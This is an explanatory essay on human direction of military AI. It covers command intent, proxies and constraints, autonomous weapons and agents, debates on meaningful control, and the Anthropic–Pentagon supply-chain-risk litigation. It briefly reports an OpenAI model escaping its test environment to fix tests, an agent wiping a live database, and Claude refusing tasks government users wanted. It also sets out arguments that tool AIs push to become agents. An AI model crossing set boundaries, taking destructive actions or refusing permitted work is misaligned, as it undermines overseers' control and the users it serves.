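# Human direction of military AI and the specification of its objectives

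## How people, weapons and AI systems are given military tasks

Military AI is software, or a machine run by software, that does work for an armed force that would normally take human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, planning a convoy or choosing what to attack. Armed forces have had such systems for decades. In the 1990s the United States planned the movement of troops and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to recognise and classify targets in large amounts of battlefield data. In the same year Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which can draft, summarise and reason about almost any subject. Whoever is typing to a language model gives it a task in ordinary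 words, as commanders do with soldiers, whereas the builders of a single-purpose program fix its purpose when they write it.

### From a political aim to a unit's task

In an invented case, a government at war wants its northern province to hold out through the winter, and a single road from the port supplies the province. The order to keep that road open passes from the government to a theatre commander and then to a battalion, and at every level people write down less than they mean.

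| Level | What people write down | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim (government) | The province stays under its own government and gets through the winter. | The residents should still want that government in spring. The war should not spread over the border. |
| Military objective (theatre commander) | The road from the port stays open to supply convoys until 1 April. | Food and medicine count as well as ammunition. Farmers and ambulances need the road too. |
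| Unit task (battalion) | Secure the 40 kilometres between the two bridges and escort two convoys a day. | Both bridges stay standing. Nobody flattens the roadside villages to deny the enemy cover. |

Officers seldom need the right-hand column written down. A captain given only the battalion's task would not close the road to all traffic, even though an empty road is much easier to secure. The captain knows what a supply road is for, has had some training in the law of war, and can radio headquarters when in doubt.

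*Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its method and the end state the commander wants, so that subordinates can act without further orders. For a battalion protecting food convoys, the purpose might be to feed a province until spring, the method to rely on escorts and patrols, and the end state that trucks can travel alone by April. If the enemy blows up a bridge and the radio fails, a lieutenant who knows this intent can send the convoy across a ford without new orders. Commanders practise *mission command* when they decide what to do and why, and leave subordinates to decide how.

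*Rules of engagement* are orders from a higher authority that set when, where and against whom troops may use force. On the supply road, they might allow soldiers to fire on anyone attacking a convoy, forbid them to fire on a car just because it comes close, and require the brigade commander's approval for air strikes.

Suppose the battalion also has software to help guard the road. Its *objective* is what people set it to achieve, whether they express that in words, as a mathematical function or through training. Here, the objective is to keep the road open to supply convoys. The software can't directly measure whether the road is open, so an engineer picks a quantity it can count, such as the number of attacks on convoys each week. This measurable stand-in is called a *proxy*. However, attacks also fall to zero in any week when no convoy drives. Counting the convoys that arrive is better,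 but it still doesn't account for an ambulance waiting behind them.

A *constraint* is a limit that the system may not cross, however much crossing it would help the objective. For example, the system may not strike within 500 metres of the clinic, even against a confirmed ambush party. The *specification* is the full statement of the system's task, including the objective, the constraints and the conditions under which they apply. Here, they apply to this stretch of road, until 1 April, under the current rules of engagement. The specification has to include whatever the captain would have supplied from experience, or the system has to infer it.

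### Three kinds of system

An *autonomous weapon system* selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. One current example is the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it). Russia has deployed it widely in Ukraine, and it reportedly uses AI to find targets by itself, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025).

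The definition is not fully settled. The United States has given the United Nations a similar one, and critics reply that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The Belfer Center's version is slightly different because it depends on whether the weapon can operate without real-time supervision. A gun that fires by itself but needs a watchful operator meets the first definition but arguably not the Belfer Center's. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. American policy is based on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that dates from 2012 and also covers semi-autonomous functions and armed vehicles with crews aboard. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year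 after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

A *decision-support system* is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) describes it as merging intelligence and other data streams for commanders and greatly speeding up targeting. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are similar systems that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. On the supply road, such a system might rank a dozen suspected ambush sites and leave an officer to choose which ones to search. If the officer has time for only three and takes the top three, the officer has formally made the decision, but the ranking has in effect determined which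 nine go unsearched.

An *AI agent* is a model that has tools, memory and a task, and chooses and carries out its own sequence of steps. *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), from the American defence research centre CSIAC, contrasts agents with traditional AI because they act "with minimal human intervention". An agent assigned to keep the road open could send a drone to look at a culvert, read the footage, rewrite the convoy schedule and message the drivers, without a person choosing any of those steps. A Belfer Center paper on war planning proposes similar work, including forecasting fuel and ammunition shortages and helping to prioritise targets as battlefield conditions change.

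The current example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. It builds on the Palantir technology that underpins Maven. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025). The release also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, it is a decision-support system that works as an agent.

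When an agent makes a mistake, the result can be an action and not just bad advice, as with advisory software. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes Illia Pashkov, the founder of a technology company, on a firm whose agent wiped a live database. The wording of the task also matters more with agents. The European aerospace company Airbus (2026) envisions a "mesh" of agents across every level of the armed forces, in which a commander types a task in everyday language and the agents work out the rest. This is a vendor's vision, but under it the typed sentence and the agents' interpretation of it would do the job that the whole chain of orders does on the supply road.

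Some analysts would divide these systems differently. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose to single out any military system that depends on machine learning, carries the risks specific to it, and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. Both proposals would subject much targeting software to the scrutiny now given to weapons. They have a good case, since a ranking of targets can direct a strike as surely as a seeker head can. The older division is still useful because it identifies the last step a person takes, whether that is launching the weapon, choosing from the list, or giving the agent its task.

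### In, on and off the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's role while the system operates. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for someone's approval before each attack. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human *off the loop*, or outside it, the system acts unsupervised.

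Simmons-Edler and colleagues think these labels are too vague to base regulation on. A loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that the AI carries out alone, so its label can change with the mission. Software that advises a commander may influence a lethal decision without carrying it out.

The labels also leave out what people decided before the moment of attack. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals using simple, predictable tracking functions. Nobody needs to be in the loop once it is in the air. Its objective is still clear, because its designers built it to hit radars and an officer decided where and when to launch it.

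If an officer must approve every strike, the program that ranks threats on the supply road has a human in the loop. But the officer may have had no part in deciding what counts as a threat. An engineer may have decided months earlier that vehicles moving at night should score highly, or the program may have picked up that pattern from old data without anyone deciding it. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders stay in charge of every decision with Agent Network has the same gap. It covers who approves an option, but not who told the agents what to look for or what makes one option rank above another.

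### The scale of use in 2026

The most widely used American system is mainly for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

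A day after that report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure. The two figures conflict, because the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on. Mazol's may have been out of date, since the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had already counted more than 1.6 million users in June (CDAO, 2026). Either way, more than half of the department has tried the platform.

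The count of agents is even rougher. A senior official said in April that staff had made 100,000 agents with GenAI.mil, and the figure in the June notice was in the hundreds of thousands. Neither figure shows how many agents are still running or what they do, and many may be only saved routines for formatting reports. But an intelligence security official at the Pentagon told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and thought governing them all was nearly impossible. Mazol also said that the department will put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

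Maven has fewer users but is much more directly involved in the use of force. Harper reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after demand jumped with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps has had a wider licence for it since 1 October. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure measures output, which is itself a proxy for success. It does not show how many of those targets the software proposed, how long anyone spent checking them, or whether hitting them served the aim of the campaign.

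Other countries are also spending on military AI. The Belfer Center cites estimates that worldwide military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Ukraine has used Palantir's software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence for long-range strikes. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

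Outsiders, meanwhile, now find it harder to see who is responsible for the American systems. A presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes only the technology's name, and Stanley's office is now the Super Intelligence Office. In November the office's website listed only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

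Suppose an AI agent assigned to keep a supply road open cancels tonight's convoy because the ambush risk is high. One question is whether the agent only carried out a purpose that people gave it, as a rifle or a radio does, or made part of the choice itself. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, objects to the word "use" as "the verb of tools" and wants officers to command agents as subordinates. Even if the purpose came entirely from people, a second question is whether they specified it correctly, so that a system that did exactly what they specified would also do what they meant.

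## Whether a military AI system is a tool

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel debated in the journal *Science* whether people still control a machine that learns. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener thought that the makers of such programs had already lost some control over them, a view Samuel dismissed as a belief in magic.

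### Wiener and Samuel

The checkers program scored every legal move. It measured a few things, such as the pieces it would gain, how freely its pieces could move and how many squares it would control, multiplied each by a weight and added the results. Then it played the move with the highest score. Between games, it reviewed its record and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won.

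Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc* gives the example of a game-playing program that might weight command, mobility and pieces at 10, 3 and 2, or at 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move gains a unit of command, and another gains a unit of mobility and two pieces. With the first set of weights, the moves score 10 and 7. With the second, they score 9 and 12, so the program now plays the other move, although nobody has rewritten its code. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

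In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine could produce only what people had put into it, and that they could therefore always step in and change its course. He argued that stopping a machine takes information as well as power. He compared the operators of a very fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their legs are. The operators have a working off switch but don't know when to press it. The problem is worse when the machine learns, because its designers lose track of how it reaches its conclusions.

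His military example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for who wins. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. A learning machine for war was a realistic idea. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that the US Navy funded the Perceptron, an early neural network, because it wanted a computer that could learn to deal with increasingly complex operations.

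Samuel replied that September that a machine "does not possess a will" and, except for occasional malfunctions, returns only what people have put in. If it seems to have intentions, he argued, the programmer either specified them in advance or specified rules for deriving them from other intentions. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in draft comments on Wiener's work, still found Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

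Samuel's argument holds up well on the question of aims. His program only ever played to win at checkers, as he had built it to do. The same is true of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, points out that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. It will choose a move with a 90% chance of a narrow win over one with an 89% chance of a large win. Human players find this odd, but it follows from a choice the designers made.

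The argument is weaker for systems that learn from examples. The programmer of a neural network specifies how the network adjusts itself and what data it learns from, but does not write the rules it ends up with. If the threat-ranking program on the supply road learned from old data to give night-time vehicles high scores, Samuel's principle still holds as a matter of cause and effect, because the pattern came from something people put in, but nobody intended it.

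A model can also take a step that its makers had tried to prevent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes how OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Samuel could call this a subsidiary intention, because the model was working on the task its testers had set, but the testers had also set the boundary it crossed.

Wiener's argument needs qualifying too. In *God and Golem*, he granted that, in one sense, the designer builds in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But he answered that the designer need not have foreseen the machine's habits, since Samuel would have easily beaten his checkers program if he had foreseen its habits. Wiener also reported, however, that Samuel, who was no checkers expert, could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Even when Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves,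 he could have switched it off at any time. A launch machine that was equally hard to predict would act very fast, and its results would be irreversible. The peaceful decades behind Samuel's 1981 verdict are weak evidence about such a machine because, as he noted, people had mainly used computers to store and process information.

Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel was right that people supply the aims, at least when a program has a fixed goal, but Wiener was also right that people may fail to foresee how a machine will pursue those aims, or to stop it in time. Wiener's war-game warning depends on Samuel's premise, because a machine that wins on points does exactly what its scoring rules reward. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay Wiener drafted in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask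 and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

### Control that people set in advance

Wood (2026) argues that a weapon nobody can recall after launch is still under human control, provided that people set the right limits beforehand. Wood is arguing mainly against campaign groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, which want meaningful human control over each attack. Wood objects that such a rule would outlaw anti-missile systems already in service, which often have to fire faster than a person could approve. Anti-tank mines also explode without anyone supervising them at that moment.

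Wood's main example is a thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F, and it then runs the heating and cooling without further instructions. The room stays at 72°F because that person wanted it to. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that uses machine learning to improve its estimates of how warm its owner feels, and that accepts new settings only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. In Wood's view, the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and was at fault for forgetting the visitor.

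The military counterpart is a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that can do it. The soldier limits when and where the weapon can operate and what it can target. If the weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers, the soldier might use it only at night, when few bulldozers are working. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, someone who knew and accepted the risk was still in control of it. Wood takes two terms from the writer Sean Welsh: the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, control depends on having people in the policy loop.

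The argument holds only if the person launching the weapon knows it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and if everyone involved acts in good faith. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and so concedes a good deal to Wiener, whose example was a machine that kept changing its own weights. A system that finished learning before deployment and was tested in its final form can still qualify.

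Wood is less consistent about how much foresight control requires. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is using that control criminally. By that standard, almost any use of a weapon would involve meaningful control, and the word "meaningful" would add nothing. Elsewhere Wood says that a system extends someone's will when that person can reasonably foresee the results, which is a more useful standard.

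Wood contrasts such *will-extending* systems with *will-offloading* ones, which lead people to hand over the decision. Decision-support software is the typical example. Before launching an autonomous weapon, an officer has to think about targets, bystanders and possible errors. An analyst working from a ranked list sees the machine's answer first, and automation bias makes it easy to accept. An autonomous weapon may therefore be more of a tool than software that only makes suggestions, even if nobody can recall the weapon after launch.

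Wood allows that good design and training can keep decision-support software from having this effect. Conversely, people can use a weapon without exercising much judgment of their own. An officer who copies the top entries of a ranking into a munition's target settings has handed over the decision before the launch, and the munition carries out a choice the officer barely made. Wood's two labels therefore fit ways of using a system better than types of equipment.

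### Reasons, responsibility and surprise

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set a stricter standard. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons, and they derive two conditions for machines from it. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that the system's results lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood what was at stake.

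Tracking goes further than an engineer's usual idea of control, which is about whether turning the wheel turns the car. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends on whether the system's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and goals.

Suppose the battalion on the supply road launches a munition to attack armoured vehicles in a small area for one hour, and twenty minutes later the two sides agree to a ceasefire. The officer no longer has a reason to attack, but the munition flies on, so it fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect autonomous weapons in general to fail it. Wood replies that international law doesn't require weapons to follow reasons, and that no weapon follows them.

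Wood's reply works well for an artillery shell, which is in the air for about a minute. Much more can change in an hour, and more still in a month, so what the officer wanted at launch becomes a worse guide to what the officer wants now. Wood partly accepts this, and says that precautions must grow with the time and distance between release and impact. In practice, the tracking condition would require engineers to build a munition that can respond to the ceasefire, while Wood's account might require the officer to cut the hour to ten minutes.

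The tracing condition addresses the *responsibility gap*, which the philosophers Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) made prominent. Suppose an autonomous weapon that has learned to recognise targets kills a family in a car. The programmers did not choose that strike and could not have predicted it. The commander launched a weapon that had passed its tests. Blaming or punishing the weapon would be pointless. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, nobody seems to be responsible for these deaths. Matthias and Sparrow conclude that there may be killings for which nobody is responsible, even in principle.

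Wood answers that the person who launched the weapon knowingly accepted the risk. This is convincing when that person could estimate the risk, as with the bulldozers, but much less so when nobody could. An army can't solve the problem just by naming someone as responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who lacked them would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

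Simpson imagines a ship's operator who has to hold down a button while a defence system shoots at 1,000 drones in five seconds, or one every five milliseconds. The operator is in the loop but can't assess a single shot. Simpson thinks making the operator liable for mistakes would be exploitative, however convenient it might be for the navy.

Wiener suspected that some people would welcome the gap. In *God and Golem* he described the wish to avoid responsibility for a disastrous decision by shifting it to a machine that seems objective but that nobody fully understands. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges.

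Simpson mainly argues that armed forces will want AI partly for results they can't foresee. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee shocked the commentators. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and it later looked like the move that won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it in military planning too. Software might propose sending a tank into a town where officers would normally send infantry. It might have calculated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that the tank's speed and firepower will win a crucial bridge, but the commander may not see that calculation. The commander can then rely only on the system's general record, which may be out of date if the enemy has adapted.

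This is a problem for Wood's foresight condition, because the most valuable advice may be the advice that users could least have predicted. The commander can still know that the bridge matters, and how many soldiers are worth risking for it, without knowing why a tank is the best way to take it. But this sort of trust is less suited to war than to Go, where the rules settle who has won and a strange move that wins is therefore a good move. In war, a strange plan might take the bridge but wreck the town that the bridge serves.

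Simpson concludes that responsibility will shift from commanders to the institutions that test, approve and regulate the software. On this view, a commander who uses the software as instructed deserves neither blame for bad outcomes nor praise for good ones. Simpson holds that some person or body is always responsible, though it is possible that nobody deserves blame.

Nichols wants officers to command agents as subordinates, but would put the responsibility back on the commander. Unlike a human subordinate, an agent can't answer for what it does, so the commander has to own all the authority and risk.

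Under this rule someone is always responsible, but the rule is fair only if commanders can know what their agents do well. The evidence Nichols gives on that is mixed. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six of its attempts. Yet it twice got a ten-second task wrong, although a model from three years earlier had managed it. An officer used to judging people would not expect that combination. It would be fairer to hold commanders responsible for the task, the limits and the decision to use an agent, and whoever approved the agent responsible for how reliably it works within those limits.

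### Whether a tool stays a tool

These arguments assume that armed forces can choose how much to hand over to AI. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about whether that choice will last. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool displays the answer while the agent carries it out. Because the calculation is a separate step, programmers can choose what comes after it. Such a tool has no reason to trick its users, since it isn't trying to get its plan adopted.

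In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes this proposal and argues it won't survive competition. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the overall speed. A rival who drops the check doesn't face this limit. People may also stop improving the decisions. Mixed teams of humans and chess programs once benefited from human judgement, but from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern expects the same pressure in war, and thinks rivalry with Russia and China is pushing the Pentagon towards fully autonomous drones.

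Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's best plan may involve turning the tool into an agent. If planning software has to find the best way to protect the supply road with the battalion's resources, the software is one of those resources, so it might well recommend that the battalion let it fly the drones.

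The argument from speed is strong for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. It is much weaker for a strike on a bridge that will still be there tomorrow, since delaying the strike ten minutes for a check would do almost no harm. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change.

The argument from intelligence is less certain. Many current agents are language models that learned mostly by predicting text and were later given tools and memory by developers. The same model can therefore work as a tool or as an agent. This supports Karnofsky's claim that programmers can separate the two, but it also means that turning one into the other takes little work. The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, but that is a policy that a later order could change.

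### Four tests

People who call a military system a tool may mean that it serves only its users' aims, that people can foresee its effects, that someone can stop it, or that someone is accountable for it. A naval mine, a ship's automatic defence system and an AI agent that plans strikes differ in which of these descriptions fit them.

| Test | Naval mine | Ship's automatic defence system | AI agent that plans strikes |
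|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aims does it serve? | Those of the navy that laid it | The crew's | Its users', mixed with priorities from its training |
| Can people foresee its effects? | What sets it off, but not which ship | Mostly | Often not |
| Can anyone stop it? | Hardly, once it is in the water | Yes, within seconds | Yes, until an officer approves the strike |
| Who answers for it? | The navy that laid it | The captain and the navy | Several people and bodies, with no settled division |

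A simple contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. It has no purpose apart from that of the navy that laid it, and the navy knows exactly what sets it off. But the mine can't distinguish a warship from a ferry, and it may still be there after the war ends. Unless it has a timer, someone has to find and clear it. Even so, few people would hesitate to call it a tool or hold the navy responsible.

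The Phalanx gun system protects ships by firing a dense stream of rounds at incoming missiles. According to Simpson, it can fire with an operator's approval or fire freely while the operator watches. It engages targets between 5.5 and 1.5 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 13 seconds, so an operator has only that long to notice that the system is tracking a friendly aircraft. The captain makes the more important decision earlier, when choosing whether to let the system fire freely where the ship is operating. That choice is the policy loop, and the captain can reasonably answer for it because few things fly fast and straight at a warship.

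The strike-planning agent does best on the test where the mine does worst, because an officer can stop any strike by withholding approval, as long as every strike needs it. The agent's steps are much harder to foresee, because it works them out itself, and the staff may value it for plans they would not have thought of. The staff wrote its objective, but it may also favour some targets because of patterns in its training data that nobody chose. If a strike goes wrong, the approving officer, the staff who wrote the task, the office that cleared the software and the company that trained the model all have some part in it.

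A defence ministry could truthfully call this agent a tool if it meant that officers can reject its plans, but it would be wrong to imply that the plans reflect only those officers' aims. The staff, the company and the training data may all have shaped what the agent pursues, although the company may have had no authority to decide what the army should attack.

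## Who has authority over the objectives

At least six groups direct a military AI system, from the legislators who fund it to the company that trained its model. If software that ranks likely ambush sites along a supply road puts a harmless farm track high on its list, the cause might be an order, a setting, a missing data feed or something the model learned in training, and different people would have to correct each one.

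| Who | How they shape the system | What they can change once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws and budgets | The law and the money, usually over months or years |
| Government | Policy, contracts, choice of supplier | Which systems the forces may use, and for what |
| Commander | The mission, its limits, who approves strikes | The task and its limits, often within minutes |
| Operator | Typed instructions, settings, approvals | The next instruction, and whether to accept the output |
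| Integrator | Standing instructions, data feeds, tools | All of these, without retraining the model |
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, terms of use | On a classified network, very little until the next version |

An *integrator* is the company or team that builds a model into a working military system. Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model, reached the Pentagon through integrators. Defence staff have used a version called Claude Gov on partners' platforms since March 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Other contractors build Claude into their own products.

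Integrators get little attention, but they decide much of what a system can take into account. In the supply road example, the integrator would write the standing instruction to protect the clinic and decide whether the agent receives the ambulance service's radio traffic. Without that traffic, the agent would not have the ambulances' locations, even if a commander ordered it to let them through.

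The developer has the opposite problem, with great influence before delivery and almost none afterwards. Lin found that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

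Legislatures act slowly, though some writers also want them to set the ethical weights in a system's objective. Congress passed the two procurement laws at the centre of the Anthropic dispute in 2010 and 2018, before the Pentagon had large language models. A government can give orders much faster. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned Claude in two social media posts a little over an hour apart, but they allowed six months to remove it.

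### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a January 2026 memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders, requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. This language lets the department use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's usual terms. Defense One reported that Hegseth also barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

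Anthropic already had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

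In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

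Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

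Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. The 2018 law refers instead to "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate". Both require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

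On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic under the 2010 law. Michael's four-page risk memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that the company had such access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that. Anthropic's public criticism set it apart, and Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for it. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert acts such as hacking and does not cover openly insisting on contract terms.

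The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they weighed one company's financial losses against a court telling the military how to buy AI during a war. They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, and much of the case depended on the answer.

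On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. In the court's opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. In Katsas's view, this left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed. He rejected the free speech claim because the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

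The record behind these two incidents is fairly thin. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive raised a question with a software vendor. Nobody showed that the company tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but the majority relied on the commander's uncertainty about what Claude would do, for which they are somewhat better evidence.

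It was enough because Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao read the 2018 law as not requiring bad intent. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. On this reading, what Anthropic does to Claude matters regardless of its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk.

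Henderson's objection is persuasive. A gun maker that fits a safety catch also designs its product to deny a function. If motive doesn't matter, the definition covers nearly all suppliers, and the main protection left is the secretary's own finding that exclusion is necessary. The text does support the majority in one respect, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010.

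On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

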